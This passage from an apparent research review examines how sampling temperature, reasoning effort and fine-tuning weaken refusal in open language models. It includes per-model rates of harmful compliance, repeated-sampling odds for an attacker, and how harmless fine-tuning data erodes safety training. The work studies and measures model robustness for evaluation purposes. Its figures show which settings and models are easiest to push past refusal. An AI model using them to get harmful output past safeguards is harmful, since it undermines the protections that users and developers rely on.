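| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% → 83.9% | 90.8% → 91.8% |
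| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% → 78.7% | 91.9% → 84.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% → 80.4% | 85.3% → 85.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% → 78.6% | 88.3% → 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% → 75.7% | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% → 71.9% | 94.2% → 93.0% |

All seven models refused fewer harmful requests at the higher temperature, as expected when most margins are positive. The drop varied as much within families as between them. It was 1.2 to 6.4 points among the Gemma 4 models, 2.4 to 9.6 points among the Qwen models, and 1.8 points for the single Llama model. Incoherent replies count as failures in both columns and made up as much as 7.2% of the replies from Qwen3.8-27B, so at least about 2.4 points of its 9.6-point drop came from coherent replies that didn't refuse.

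In the second column, five of the seven models answered a slightly larger share of harmless requests at $T=2$. This is more surprising, because the models answer most harmless requests, and at first glance the formula implies that they should refuse more of them at this temperature. The formula can still fit the result if the margins on ordinary harmless requests are far below zero, while the few harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses have margins only slightly above zero. Raising the temperature would then remove some mistaken refusals and create hardly any new ones.

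XSTest's safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, so their margins are probably closer to zero. On these prompts, Qwen3.8-27B's answer rate fell from 94.4% to 82.8%. Incoherent text can explain at most 7.2 points of that 11.6-point drop, so the model must have refused more often, as the formula predicts. The other models changed less, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed.

Evidence that the direction differs between models is weaker for harmful requests. At $T=2$, Gemma-4-E2B refused 1.6 percentage points more of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, or about three prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased harmfulness scores in Llama-based models and had no discernible effect in Mistral-based ones. Experiments so far show large differences in the size of the effect, but they don't yet show convincingly that temperature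 alone raises refusal of harmful requests in one model and lowers it in another.

The choice of seed also added more noise than expected for this many prompts. In Gemma-4-E4B, the share of WildJailbreak greedy refusals that remained refusals at $T=2$ had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across the ten seeds, compared with about 1.1 points if the replies to the 967 prompts had been independent draws. This may be because sampling software can reuse the same random numbers for every prompt that shares a seed, so one sequence affects many replies at once. The ten-seed average is still accurate to within a few points, but a single run at $T=2$ would be a poor basis for ranking these models.

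### How often the label changes

A refusal rate is an average over prompts, so it can stay the same while individual replies become less predictable. To measure this, Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from HarmBench and an older set, AdvBench, to four models, each under 20 sampling configurations (four temperatures with five seeds each). A judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. The table shows the share of prompts whose five labels at a given temperature were not all the same.

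| Model | $T=0$ | $T=0.3$ | $T=0.7$ | $T=1$ | Rise from $T=0$ to $T=1$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 13.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 6.4 |

The rises in the two Qwen generations differ by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 points between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and 10.8 points between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The two Qwen models therefore differ about as much as models from separate families do. Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the 7.2-point gap, which has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.4 points if the four flip rates involved are treated as independent.

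However, the two models reply differently, which might explain part of it. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers unless the user turns this off. Larsen kept the default chat templates and capped replies at 512 tokens, so some of Qwen3-8B's replies may have ended before the answer began.

Flips occur even at temperature 0, although greedy decoding should give the same reply every time. Larsen found that Llama-3.1-8B gave identical text across all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%. This is probably because graphics processors add numbers in different orders when they handle prompts in batches. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and everything after that token may then differ. The judge's inconsistency also causes some flips. The increase in flip rate from $T=0$ to $T=1$ is therefore a better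 measure of sensitivity to temperature than the rate at $T=1$ alone, which includes the flips that already occur at $T=0$.

Many of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. Across all 20 configurations, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. That figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when he counted them as compliance.

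The unstable prompts are mostly the ones the margin formula would suggest. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, and models complied with them 46% of the time, which suggests margins near zero. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable.

### The average rate and the stability of replies

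A third invented model has a margin of 1 on half of its prompts and −1 on the other half. Its refusal rate is exactly 50% at every temperature, because the losses on one half cancel the gains on the other. Under greedy decoding, repeated replies to a prompt always get the same label, but at $T=1$, five replies to the same prompt don't all get the same label 79% of the time. A researcher who recorded only the refusal rate would conclude that temperature had no effect on this model.

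Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits per weight) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations. Higher temperatures made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable, even where the average harm rate changed only modestly. The flip rate reached 53.0% at $T=1$, but this was the highest value they found, so it is a poor guide to how a typical model behaves.

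Prasad and Pal also tested whether compression and temperature together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They usually didn't. Compression to 4 bits left the harm rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safeguards and saw its harm rate rise from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare, because they depend on how many replies the experimenter draws. If a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ replies don't all agree is

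$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

For a prompt with a margin of 4 at $T=1$, the flip rate is 8.7% with five replies and 30.4% with twenty, even though the model is no less stable in the second case. Reports of a flip rate should therefore state the number of replies, and comparisons between models should use the same number for each.

An attacker cares about the chance of getting at least one harmful reply in $K$ tries. If each reply is independently harmful with probability $q$, that chance is $1-(1-q)^K$. If we assume for simplicity that every non-refusal is harmful, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 on the prompt with a margin of 4 increases the chance of a harmful reply from 1.8% to 11.9% in a single try, and from 16.6% to 71.9% in ten tries.

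Huang and colleagues first raised the concern about decoding settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-ran their experiments and found much the same process in Llama 2 13B Chat as in the invented model. The average harm rate from a single reply hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts did. Many prompts that had often drawn a harmful reply did so less often, while others went from almost never drawing one to occasionally drawing one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the occasional harmful replies added up over the 49 replies sampled for each prompt.

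Repeated tries are less dangerous when the harmful replies are concentrated in a few prompts. For the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding, 6.2% of replies at $T=2$ were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had this chance, ten replies would include at least one non-refusal for 47% of prompts. Howard and colleagues' figures imply that the true share was at most 27%. Applying the formula to a model's average rate therefore overstates the risk, so experimenters have to count successes for each prompt.

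Howard and colleagues made that count for all seven models. Among the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, harmless ones included, this is the share with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies:

| Model | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
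| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks the most robust at $T=1$, with less than half the non-refusal rate of the next-best model, but Gemma-4-12B has a slightly lower rate at $T=2$. At that temperature, Gemma-4-12B's rate is also well under half that of Gemma-4-E4B. A non-refusal may be vague or useless rather than harmful, so these rates are upper limits on what an attacker would gain.

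Larsen estimated how many times an attacker would have to try a prompt before a model complied. The median expected number of tries was two, but that figure covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and prompt in which the model complied at least once in 20 replies. It leaves out most prompts with a low but real chance of success, because 20 replies would usually miss them, so it understates how many tries a typical prompt would take.

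### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies, and whether it refuses depends on what it wrote there. Temperature affects every token of that chain, so a single margin no longer describes a prompt well. For the same request, one chain of thought could make a refusal almost certain, while another could make an answer almost certain. In that case, temperature would act mainly by changing which chain the model writes.

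Many of these models also have a setting for how much they reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the standard and reasoning modes of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and each model's refusal rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The wording of refusals changed more, with the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no explanation falling from 18.3% to 8.9%, but the other models didn't consistently follow that pattern.

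Effort can matter more when something in the prompt pushes the model towards bad conduct. In a preliminary experiment, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how much more permissive models became when instructed to pursue profit. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the instruction raised the rate of permissive decisions by about 20 points at low and default effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted the instruction in the main experiment, also resisted it at every effort level. Effort seems to affect the models differently, but each condition had only ten trials, and the three resistant models had little room to improve.

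Effort is also hard to hold constant across models. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with US employment law, found that raising effort from low to high made all three tested models reason more, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's thinking roughly tripled in length. That model also ran at temperature 0 in the baseline and at temperature 1 with thinking on, so its results can't separate the effect of thinking from that of temperature.

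Even with open models, turning thinking off, or changing the effort level in OpenAI's gpt-oss, can also alter the chat template or system prompt, according to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or". To isolate the amount of thinking, the experimenters kept the template fixed, varied only the number of thinking tokens, and plotted each effect against the number the model actually used. The same design would suit a study of refusal, provided the temperature also stays fixed. It would show how refusal changes with the amount of thinking in each model, whatever its developer means by "low" or "high" effort.

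## How fine-tuning changes refusal, and why the size depends on the model

Fine-tuning changes a prompt's refusal margin, whereas temperature changes only how often the model departs from its most likely opening. Training a chat model on maths problems or everyday questions can lower the margin on harmful requests, even though the person training it usually isn't trying to change refusal. The size of the drop varies widely between models.

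### How harmless examples weaken refusal

Supervised fine-tuning makes the desired reply more probable one token at a time. If the model gives the desired token $y$ a probability of $p_y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its slope with respect to the score of any token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the desired token and 0 for every other. Training therefore pushes the desired token's score up in proportion to $1-p_y$. If the model already gave that token a probability of 0.95, the push is 0.05. If it gave the token a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98.

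Harmless training questions can produce large pushes even though a chat model would answer most of them anyway, because the training replies can open differently from the model's own. If the model tends to begin with "Sure! Here are" and the training reply begins with "1.", the push on the first token is large.

The optimizer can change the scores only by changing the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights when it reads a harmful request. The chat template also puts the same marker just before every reply. Training that favors direct answers after that marker can therefore favor them even when the request is harmful. If none of the training examples opens with a refusal, nothing in the data counteracts this effect.

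Changing the first few tokens of a reply is often enough to turn a refusal into an answer, since a reply that begins with "1." usually goes on to list the steps. Cao and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Qi and colleagues, say that safety training mainly changes how replies begin. If so, fine-tuning can undo much of that training's effect with little change to the rest of the reply.

This account predicts that training a model on its own answers should do little damage. If the answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, then at the start of training token $i$ is the desired token with probability $p_i$, so its average slope is $p_i-p_i=0$.

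In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, two similar sets of everyday instructions, and then trained the model on its own answers. The model became only slightly more harmful, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was safer than before. Training on the datasets' original answers did far more damage. The training procedure itself therefore seems fairly harmless, and most of the damage comes from answers whose content or style is new to the model.

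That test covered only one model, and it may not have been a chat model. The paper describes its models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions without "Instruct" in their names, which have not been post-trained. If Fraser and colleagues used those, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the rise in harmfulness may come from learning to follow instructions.

### What changes inside the model

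A fine-tuned model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but is less likely to act on the difference. Cao and colleagues tested which explanation held using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. They fitted probes for harmfulness on eight starting models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

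In every version, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before at the last token of the request. This held even for a version of Mistral's Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank at the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its reply. It fell to a median of 38% of its original size in fine-tunes that raised the harm rate by at least 10 points, and to a median of 87% in the others.

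The bank-robbery request from the opening section is one example. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, its score at that token fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but only to 1.01 after training on GSM8K.

So these models still seem to encode that a request is harmful, but the information has less influence on how the reply begins. This evidence is correlational, because a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it. On requests from sources that were not in the probes' training data, separation also fell earlier, at the last token of the request, to a median of 84% in the fine-tunes that weakened refusal.

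Fine-tuning changes refusal quickly. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the harm rate had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 training examples, compared with a final rise of 22 points after 1,600.

Probe readings at the template's last token work well for ranking fine-tunes of the same model, but not for comparing different models. Qwen3-32B kept 57% to 76% of its separation in fine-tunes that raised its harm rate by 11 to 20 points. Some fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50%, but its harm rate rose by at most 8 points.

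### The safety basin

Another explanation of why models differ is that some start closer to the point where refusal fails. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to the weights of four chat models:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta+\alpha\,d$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting weights, and $d$ is a random direction, scaled to match the size of the weights in each layer. At $\alpha=0.5$, the noise is half as large as the weights. As $\alpha$ grew, the harm rate at first stayed near its starting level, then jumped almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. Scores on knowledge tests, by contrast, declined gradually.

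Suppose the edge of the basin is 0.2 away for one model and 0.4 away for another. An update of size 0.1 leaves both safe, one of 0.3 makes only the first unsafe, and one of 0.5 makes both unsafe. An experiment would then show a difference between the models only for updates between 0.2 and 0.4. Different seeds could also put the same model on either side of its edge.

Peng and colleagues compare basins using a score they call VISAGE, which is the average safety margin (100 minus the harm rate in percent) over values of $\alpha$ from −0.5 to 0.5. The score was 90.4 for Llama-3-8B, 85.3 for Llama-2-7B, 82.0 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 77.4 for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an early chat model built on Llama 2. Without noise, the four models had similar harm rates, from 0.2% to 2.5%.

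The basin also depends on the text the model receives. Mistral-7B-v0.1's score fell from 74.1 to 20.8 without its default system prompt. Small differences in the score may not mean much, since another table in the same paper lists Vicuna-7B-v1.5 at 73.3.

The evidence that the score predicts sensitivity to fine-tuning is thin. Peng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on harmful examples. Ten examples raised the harm rate to 85.2% in Llama and 89.2% in Vicuna, and a hundred raised it to 95.4% and 96.7%. The order of the two models matches their scores, but it would match by chance half the time, and the gaps are small.

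The direction of the change also matters, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. Random noise half as large as the weights therefore hardly moves the model in the direction that a fine-tune takes, so a basin could be wide in random directions and narrow in that one. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model stayed safe over a much wider range along the line from its unaligned to its aligned weights than along a harmful direction.

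*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes that a single large step can take a model out of the basin, while many small ones might keep it inside. But small steps in the same direction add up, so they can also take the model out.

Actual fine-tuning also appears to change refusal less abruptly than the basin picture suggests. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, final harm rates ranged from 0.3% to 91.7%, with many values in between. One way to reconcile these results with the basin picture is to assume that each prompt has its own edge, the point where its refusal margin reaches zero. The overall harm rate then depends on how the margins are distributed across prompts.

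Which of two models looks more fragile can depend on the size of the fine-tuning update. Suppose one model has a margin of 3 on every prompt, while another's margins are spread evenly from 1 to 9. Under greedy decoding, both refuse every prompt. After a fine-tune that lowers every margin by 2, the first model still refuses every prompt, while the second answers 12.5% of them. If the fine-tune instead lowers every margin by 4, the first model answers every prompt and the second answers only 37.5%.

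Real fine-tunes probably don't lower all margins equally. Cao and colleagues found that the starting model's probe scores poorly predicted which requests would get through after fine-tuning. Probe scores are not refusal margins, but the result suggests that a fine-tune affects some prompts much more than others.

### Different data expose different models

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all eight models with the same LoRA recipe, so the models can be compared on several datasets. The table shows the change in harm rate in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. Code-Alpaca contains programming instructions with answers.

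| Model | Harm rate before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | +46.2 | +44.5 | +38.2 | −0.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | +41.4 | +25.2 | +58.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | +22.5 | +25.2 | +25.3 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | +22.0 | +37.2 | +8.0 | +27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | +19.2 | +14.7 | +18.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | +18.6 | +14.5 | +18.5 | +0.8 |
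| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | +14.9 | +16.9 | +13.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | +13.3 | +6.8 | +7.2 | −2.3 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the harm rate of Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as much as that of Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-12B. Which model's harm rate rises most also depends on the training data. OLMo-2-13B had by far the largest rise after training on GSM8K but nearly the smallest after training on Code-Alpaca, where Ministral-8B had the largest. Comparisons of how sensitive models are to fine-tuning should therefore specify the training data.

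Whether Llama looks more sensitive to Alpaca than Ministral also depends on the scale. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers by about the same number of percentage points in both models, but it raised the log-odds by about 4.8 in Llama and 1.8 in Ministral, because Llama started from a much lower rate. That starting rate corresponds to only 2 of the 288 test requests, so the 4.8 figure is imprecise.

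Harmless data weakened refusal in both of the largest models in the table, which have about 30 billion weights. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, but its results resemble those of the ordinary Qwen3 models. Among the three ordinary Qwen3 models, harm rates rose less in the larger ones after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but this pattern didn't hold for Dolly. The differences are also small compared with the variation between seeds. After Code-Alpaca, for instance, the three runs of Qwen3-14B had harm rates of 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. Cao and colleagues didn't test models with more than 32 billion weights, so these results may not carry over to the largest open models.

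Training all the weights raised the harm rate more than training only a LoRA adapter. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, the average harm rate was 79.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 47.2% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 46.9% and 25.6% under LoRA. The gap between the two models was also wider, at 32 percentage points instead of 21.

### Six small models and nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues studied smaller models and varied the language of the training data. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs in English and translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then trained a very small and a somewhat larger model from each of three families, with three seeds per language and either one or three passes through the data. This gave 357 models, including the 6 starting models and 27 extra runs.

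They tested each model on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers checked the translated prompts. The results below come from one pass through the data.

Gemma-3-1B became much less safe after training in every language except Irish, and its harm rate often doubled. Qwen3-0.6B's harm rate fell in every language except Chinese, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests, so the fall may reflect general damage rather than better judgment. Llama-3.2-1B always became more compliant in English tests but gave mixed results in the other languages.

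Size changed the pattern within the Gemma family. Training in English hardly affected Gemma-3-4B, and training in other languages generally lowered its harm rate on English prompts. But when Hawkins and colleagues tested the Portuguese-trained version in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as the starting model, an increase that testing only in English would have missed. Llama-3.2-3B behaved more like its smaller relative, and its harm rate on English prompts also rose after training in every language.

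Translation quality may explain some of the differences between languages, especially for Irish. Reviewers rated 17% of a sample of the Irish training data as inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% for any other language. Changes in general ability don't explain the differences between models. On a short knowledge test, higher harm rates went with better scores in Gemma-3-1B and worse scores in Llama-3.2-1B.

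#### The effect of a larger LoRA multiplier

Hawkins and colleagues multiplied LoRA's correction $BA$ by 8 in the main experiment and repeated part of it with a more cautious multiplier of 2. The table gives harm rates on English prompts with a multiplier of 2, then 8.

| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 44.1% / 65.5% | 36.8% / 72.0% | 44.8% / 76.8% |
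| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 35.0% / 38.4% | 42.1% / 49.5% | 43.0% / 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 66.8% / 69.8% | 68.6% / 72.5% | 46.0% / 36.5% |

The direction of the change is the same at both settings in all nine cases, so the aggressive setting probably did not create the differences in direction. The size of the change does depend on the setting. After training in Portuguese with a multiplier of 2, the harm rate rose by about the same amount in Gemma (6.6 points) and Llama (7.6 points). With a multiplier of 8, it rose by 41.8 points in Gemma and 15.0 in Llama. Someone who tested only the lower setting would have concluded that the two models were equally sensitive to the Portuguese data.

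Training for three passes through the data produced about the same harm rates on English prompts as training for one. After five passes, many models complied with no harmful requests, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to a collapse in the models' abilities.

#### How far the internal representations moved

Hawkins and colleagues also checked whether the models that changed most internally were the ones that became less safe. At a layer 80% of the way through each model, they subtracted the average activations on 44 harmless prompts from the average on 44 harmful ones. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved this difference.

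In four of the six models, larger movements from the starting point went with smaller changes in harm rate, the opposite of what we would expect if distance were what mattered. Small movements went with the largest rises in harm rate in both Llama models, and with falls in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The two smallest models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, showed no consistent relationship.

Training in English moved the representations furthest in five of the six models, yet it often changed the harm rate least. English could account for much of the trend, because it is an outlier among only nine training languages. Still, the result is evidence against a simple version of the basin idea in which only the distance matters, and the direction of the change seems to matter at least as much.

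### Seeds, objectives and the length of training

In their main experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on about 14,600 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, with five seeds each, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes. Runs on the model's own answers brought the total to 150 checkpoints. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes on Dolly, the harm rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Part of this range came from chance in the replies, which the experimenters sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

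Seeds also matter for the temperature effect that Fraser and colleagues found in Llama but not in Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that someone with a single Llama run could have found the opposite.

The training objective is another part of the recipe. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives while keeping the LoRA settings the same:

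- Supervised fine-tuning and DPO served as the standard methods.
- ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised loss.
- KL-regularized training penalizes the model for moving away from its original token probabilities.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" in front of each example.
- Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behavior with being asked for it.

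When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the choice of training objective had little effect on how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) succeeded. From about 200,000 tokens, the success rates diverged, rising most steeply with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time after ORPO and 9.3% after inoculation prompting, but the model trained with ORPO solved only 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

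Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the results grouped mainly by model after 25,000 tokens of training and began to group by objective at 400,000. The early grouping may mostly reflect the models' original success rates, because each model is still close to its starting point after so little training. It therefore doesn't show that the models differ in sensitivity at that stage. Comparing each model's change from its own starting rate would remove those initial differences.

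The ranking of objectives is also uncertain. Averaged over all amounts of training on GSM8K, the jailbreak success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% for KL-regularized training, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe KL-regularized training as protective at larger training budgets. On the other three datasets, all six averages lie between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the confidence intervals overlap. The training data for DPO and ORPO also included unsafe replies as examples of what to avoid, which provided safety information that the data for supervised fine-tuning didn't.

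### Why published results are hard to compare

Three studies of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K found different effects on safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after ordinary LoRA training. Cao and colleagues found a harm rate of 0.3% with all three seeds, slightly below the starting model's. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a small overall rise in harm, with a fall on one prompt set and a rise on another. The model and dataset have the same names in all three studies, but the training recipes, prompts and judges differ.

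Results for Qwen conflict in the same way. In a smaller experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, the harm rates of Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights fell after training on the English or Hindi data. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on Dolly raised the harm rates of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by 25.2 and 14.7 points. Different starting rates may explain part of the conflict. Qwen models comply with many SORRY-Bench requests before fine-tuning, so their harm rates on that benchmark could fall. Cao and colleagues used blunter requests, which the models almost always refused before fine-tuning. The training data also differed, because Hawkins and colleagues used answers from another chat model, which were probably closer to what Qwen would have written than Dolly's human-written answers.

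Studies also disagree about the effect of longer training on safety. Fraser and colleagues found that harm rates rose or stayed high with further passes through the data. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, safety generally got worse over the first two passes and then recovered. If a paper reports results only for the final model, the measured damage could therefore depend on when training stopped.

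The same problem affects research on protective methods. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the papers behind two popular variants of LoRA, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, and found that they used different layers, ranks, learning rates, lengths of training, harmful questions and judges. They also tested SafeLoRA, which limits updates that depart too far from the direction of safety training, and found that its effect depended on the model. It usually made the Llama models safer but somewhat less accurate. But when Qwen3-8B was trained on science questions, its harm rate was 5.7% with ordinary LoRA and 6.6% with even the safest version of SafeLoRA.

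Fine-tuning through a company's own service adds steps that outsiders can't see. When Fraser and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, its harm rate fell, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after training. The result can't show whether the model itself is more robust than Llama or Mistral.

Fine-tuning can also change whether a model reasons before it answers, which makes the effect on refusal harder to isolate. Cao and colleagues applied their recipe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which normally reasons first. After training on everyday or programming instructions, it almost stopped reasoning. The comparison was then between direct answers and answers that followed a chain of thought, so a change in the harm rate could come from the loss of reasoning as well as from weaker refusal.

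## Designing an experiment that can separate a model difference from noise

An experimenter who plans a comparison between models can hold the training recipe, prompts and judge fixed and measure the noise that remains. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every model under every condition, which statisticians call a crossed design. Someone who tests Llama at one temperature and Qwen at another can't tell a difference between models from a difference between temperatures.
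2. Send the same prompts in every condition, on the same software and preferably the same machine. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that results for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between rented servers.
3. Draw several replies to each prompt. For a fine-tune, also repeat the training with several seeds.
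4. Write down the primary comparison before seeing any results. It should name the models, prompts, outcome, scale and judge, for example "the shift in harm rate in Llama-3.1-8B minus the shift in Qwen3-8B, in percentage points, averaged over five training seeds".
5. Keep some prompts unused until the end. Explore freely on the rest, then run the primary comparison once on the held-out prompts.

### Which repetition answers which question

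Each kind of repetition in this procedure reduces a different uncertainty:

| What the experimenter repeats | What the result then describes |
|---|---|
| Replies to the same prompt | How this model responds to these prompts |
| Prompts | How this model responds to similar requests |
| Training seeds | What the recipe does to this starting model |
| Starting models | How the effect varies from model to model |

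For a fine-tune of one starting model, the variance of the estimated shift is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{nK}$$

where $S$ is the number of training seeds, $n$ the number of prompts and $K$ the number of replies to each prompt in each condition. The three $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances that come from the training run, the choice of prompts and the random draw of each reply. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the last two terms. The first one is the reason that many prompts can't replace training seeds, because $n$ doesn't appear in it.

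Cao and colleagues found that the highest and lowest of three seeds differed by a median of 5 points, which suggests a standard deviation between seeds of about 3 points. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points and a test with 400 prompts adds a standard error of 2 points. With one seed, the total standard error is 3.6 points. Using 4,000 prompts reduces it only to 3.1 points, while training with five seeds and keeping the 400 prompts reduces it to 2.4 points or less.

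Harm rates can vary far more than this between seeds. The harm rates in Cao and colleagues' three Alpaca runs of Llama-3.1-8B have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If two models varied this much, an experimenter would need at least seven seeds per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between them, even with unlimited prompts.

A result from a single seed can also look statistically significant when it is due to chance in that training run. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on different amounts of data. With one seed, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples changed the score by 0.010, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. With three new seeds at each size, the average scores for the two sizes were almost identical. The interval accounted for variation across test questions but not across training runs.

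How much training seeds matter relative to sampling depends on the task. Training variance was about twice the sampling variance in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), while *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that results spread about fifty times as widely across training seeds as across repeated tests of one model. Seed noise also depends on the outcome measured, so the noise in one outcome is a poor guide to the noise in another. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same Qwen3-8B safety fine-tunes differed by at most 2.3 points in harm rate but by up to 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest.

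Extra replies help most when a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In Miller's example, the chance of a given answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts. Drawing two replies per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and four cuts it by half, but no number of replies cuts it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove this noise unless greedy decoding is itself the subject of the study. In the same example, greedy decoding turns every probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between prompts. It also measures the model's behavior at a setting users may not choose.

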